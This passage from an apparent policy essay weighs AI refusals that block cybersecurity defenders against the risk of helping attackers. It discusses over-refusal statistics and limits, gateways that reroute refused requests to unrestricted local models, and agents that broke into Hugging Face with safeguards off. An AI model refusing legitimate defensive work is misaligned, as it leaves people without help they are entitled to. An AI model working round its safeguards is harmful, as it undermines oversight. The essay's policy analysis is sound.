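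Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Making a block visible helps users only if they can do something about it.

An explanation for a refusal is more useful if it identifies the sentence or file that triggered the safeguard. An analyst learns almost nothing from the label "cybersecurity", especially if the classifier reacted to a file the analyst didn't write. But a precise explanation also helps an attacker remove the offending part, so a developer could give everyone the category and give only verified users the details.

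An appeal would let a user ask a person to review a block. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly blocked 49,950 out of a million requests. If users appealed 1% of those blocks and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 42 hours in total. The developer could manage that, although appeals from attackers would add to the work.

Few people would wait for a reviewer in the middle of a one-line fix, so appeals would mostly benefit people who ask the same question later. Those people would benefit only if the developer uses successful appeals to correct the classifier. The developer could also publish how many appeals succeed, which would give a rough idea of where its safeguards go wrong.

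### Emergency access

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way round its safeguards. She slightly overstated the problem, because OpenAI had just accepted Hugging Face into its access programme. Anthropic's programme now covers incident response too, but its two-day target is too slow for an attack that can spread across a company in hours.

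A provider could run a 24-hour emergency line for victims of cyberattacks and the response firms helping them. It would loosen its safeguards for each victim or firm for perhaps three days, but only for tasks such as reading logs and decoding malware. It would still block exploit writing. Anthropic already classes the permitted tasks as benign, so allowing them should add little danger.

No provider appears to have tried an emergency line. The Hugging Face case is evidence of the need for one, but not of how well it would work. Criminals would certainly call it, and because an intruder may control the victim's email and know its passwords, the most convincing caller could be the attacker. Organisations could register names and phone numbers in advance, but those most in need of help probably wouldn't plan this carefully. The provider would also have to pay trained staff to answer calls at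 all hours.

### Models that defenders control

Hugging Face and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute both advise having a tested local model ready before an emergency. Cisco Talos calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation decides what its AI may do and sets its own safeguards. A policy change or unannounced model update in California then couldn't interrupt its work.

Since most security teams can't host a frontier-sized model, Cisco Talos also suggests an automatic fallback. The team uses a hosted model for most tasks. A gateway, which is a program between the team and the model, detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model that the team controls. Anthropic's fallback instead passes the request to another model with its own safeguards.

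The gateway first has to detect a refusal, which the software in the competition study did badly. A false alarm would only waste some computing time, but if the gateway missed a refusal, the request would never reach the second model. The team also has to maintain two systems and check that both models interpret a request the same way. A smaller model may not be good enough for the hardest requests, which could be the ones the first model refuses.

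Cisco Talos's most ambitious idea is a shared model for a whole sector. Banks, hospitals and utilities already share threat warnings through industry groups. They could also jointly pay for a model without outside restrictions, and might train it on the attacks their sector sees most. Suppose 40 hospitals split the cost of a $2 million system, paying $50,000 each. If the system can support four investigations at once, it will usually be enough. But if the same attack hits all 40 hospitals on the same day, each gets a tenth of the capacity it needs.

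The members would also have to agree on rules. A large bank might want its testing team to write exploits, while a small one might worry about sharing a system with people who do. Cisco Talos calls this the most speculative of its proposals, and it reports no trial of any of them. Cisco also sells servers and networking equipment to companies that run their own AI, so it could benefit if they follow the advice.

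More defenders running unrestricted models could give attackers more such models to use, but a hospital that downloads one more copy adds little, because attackers evidently have plenty to choose from already. The security company ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers described them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and many users aren't criminals. ThreatDown also sells protection against the threats it describes. A model that a sector trained on its own weaknesses would be riskier, because an attacker who broke into one member organization could steal it.

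### What the US government has promised defenders

On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance on several matters, including making it easier for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get cybersecurity tools. These tools include the most capable AI models "where appropriate", and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should benefit.

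These are the organisations least able to run their own models. But the order doesn't mention refusals, and the model's ordinary safeguards may still apply to a hospital that gets access. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and everything in it depends on available funds. A small utility might therefore have to pay for both the model and someone who knows how to use it.

The order also set up a voluntary clearinghouse, which may help more. Through it, agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches to distribute first. Defenders now find flaws faster than they fix them, so coordinating repairs could matter more than giving another team a better model for finding flaws.

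The order also called on officials to design a voluntary arrangement for new models. A developer can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order rules out using the arrangement to create a compulsory licence for new models.

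Progress since then has been hard to follow. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the arrangement in August but hadn't published it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that there were no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish some, based on what an organisation does. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) found that CISA was missing from the government's newest AI security project, although the June order had put it in charge of widening access.

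Publishing the criteria would have little downside for the government. It could have reason to keep the partners' names secret, since a public list might help attackers work out whom to impersonate or rob. But a rural hospital can't apply if nobody will tell it the requirements.

### Does any regulator count over-refusal?

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that precise safeguards take more work than crude ones. This passage is a recital, which explains the code's aims and sets no limit on over-refusal. The code's detailed commitments concern large-scale risks, and none appears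 to require developers to count the legitimate requests their models refuse. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists refusal training among the safeguards developers should use.

China comes closer with a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website on AI rules, the developer keeps a bank of at least 500 legitimate questions. In testing, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 of these, and must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse. The tests therefore measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers,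 which is roughly what Campbell and colleagues want.

The test is fairly crude. A model that refuses 7% of legitimate questions would still pass about one time in ten by luck. The standard is mainly for services that can influence public opinion, so the sample may contain no questions about malware or overdoses. The translators at Georgetown's CSET also question how strictly anyone can enforce its tougher requirements. But the standard shows that a regulator can write a limit on over-refusal in a couple of sentences. A European or American version could add a separate set of questions for each profession, written with the people who do the work. Developers would pay for the tests, which would be harder for a small company than for Google.

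A developer close to exceeding a limit on false positives might weaken its safeguards to pass. The limit is therefore safe only alongside a demanding test of how the model handles harmful requests, including those from skilled attackers who disguise what they want.

### Limits on Chinese and open-weight models

Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model got more attention than the attack. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that using the model was ironic, given where many cyber threats come from.

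If the American government banned companies from using such models, attackers would ignore the ban, and no American law can recall the files they already have. Defenders at honest companies would comply and have to fall back on hosted models that may refuse them, or on American open-weight models, which were about three months further behind in December. A team with verified access might hardly notice, but the engineer who fixed a product with GLM 5.3 would lose the tool that worked.

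There are reasonable arguments for some limits on using Chinese models. They could contain hidden faults, and a government may not want its hospitals to depend on a rival country's technology. These arguments are strongest when a company sends its data to a server in China, and weaker when a security team runs the model on an isolated machine to read a log. A rule that distinguished between these two uses would protect most of the data and still let defenders use the models. Limits on releasing new open-weight models could also slow attackers, but only if China adopted them too.

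### Legal protection for good-faith work

In the June order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers without authorisation. Penetration testers with a signed contract have authorisation, but researchers who test a product without asking its maker may not, even if they intend to report any flaws. The order contains no exception for good faith. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the department can withdraw that policy far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

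A statute would cost taxpayers little. The hard part would be deciding who acted in good faith, since an extortionist can also find real bugs. The provider could still refuse the work, as with tests for child abuse material.

Governments could also reduce the pressure that June's export controls put on developers to make their models refuse requests. If officials published how serious a jailbreak must be before they intervene, developers would have less reason to block harmless debugging to prevent a minor jailbreak. Officials would lose some freedom to act on a hunch, which they may be unwilling to give up when a model is new and nobody fully understands what it can do.

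### The case for staying strict

Some people draw the opposite lesson from these events, that developers should keep safeguards strict while models are still getting better at attacking, even if this hurts defenders. They point out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when their safeguards were off, and that OpenAI's newest models can break into well-defended test networks.

The best argument for this is that the two errors have different consequences. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A thousand wrongly refused analysts may each lose ten minutes, while one attack on a water supply could do irreversible damage. Developers can loosen a safeguard later, but they can't undo an attack already carried out with the model. The EU's code likewise calls for precautions when developers lack the data to assess a large-scale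 risk fully.

In October 2026, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent a letter urging the Trump administration to require safety standards and independent testing for AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also want the government to use AI more for defence. Their letter isn't about refusals, but independent testing would help settle the dispute over refusals because it could show how much a new model adds to what attackers already have.

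There is a convincing case for strict limits on abilities that only the newest closed models have, since vetted teams can use those abilities while other defenders prepare. The case is much weaker for log analysis or fixing a known flaw. Anthropic has greatly reduced its biology and cybersecurity blocks and said that its safeguards still worked. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone.

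A developer that wants to stay strict could review each restriction once an open-weight model can do the blocked task about as well. It would then have a month to lift the block or explain publicly why it still prevents enough harm to justify the burden on defenders. The developer would have to pay for regular tests of competitors' models, which Anthropic already runs when they serve its interests. The review could come too late if a test underestimates how useful the open model is to attackers, or too early if it overestimates this.
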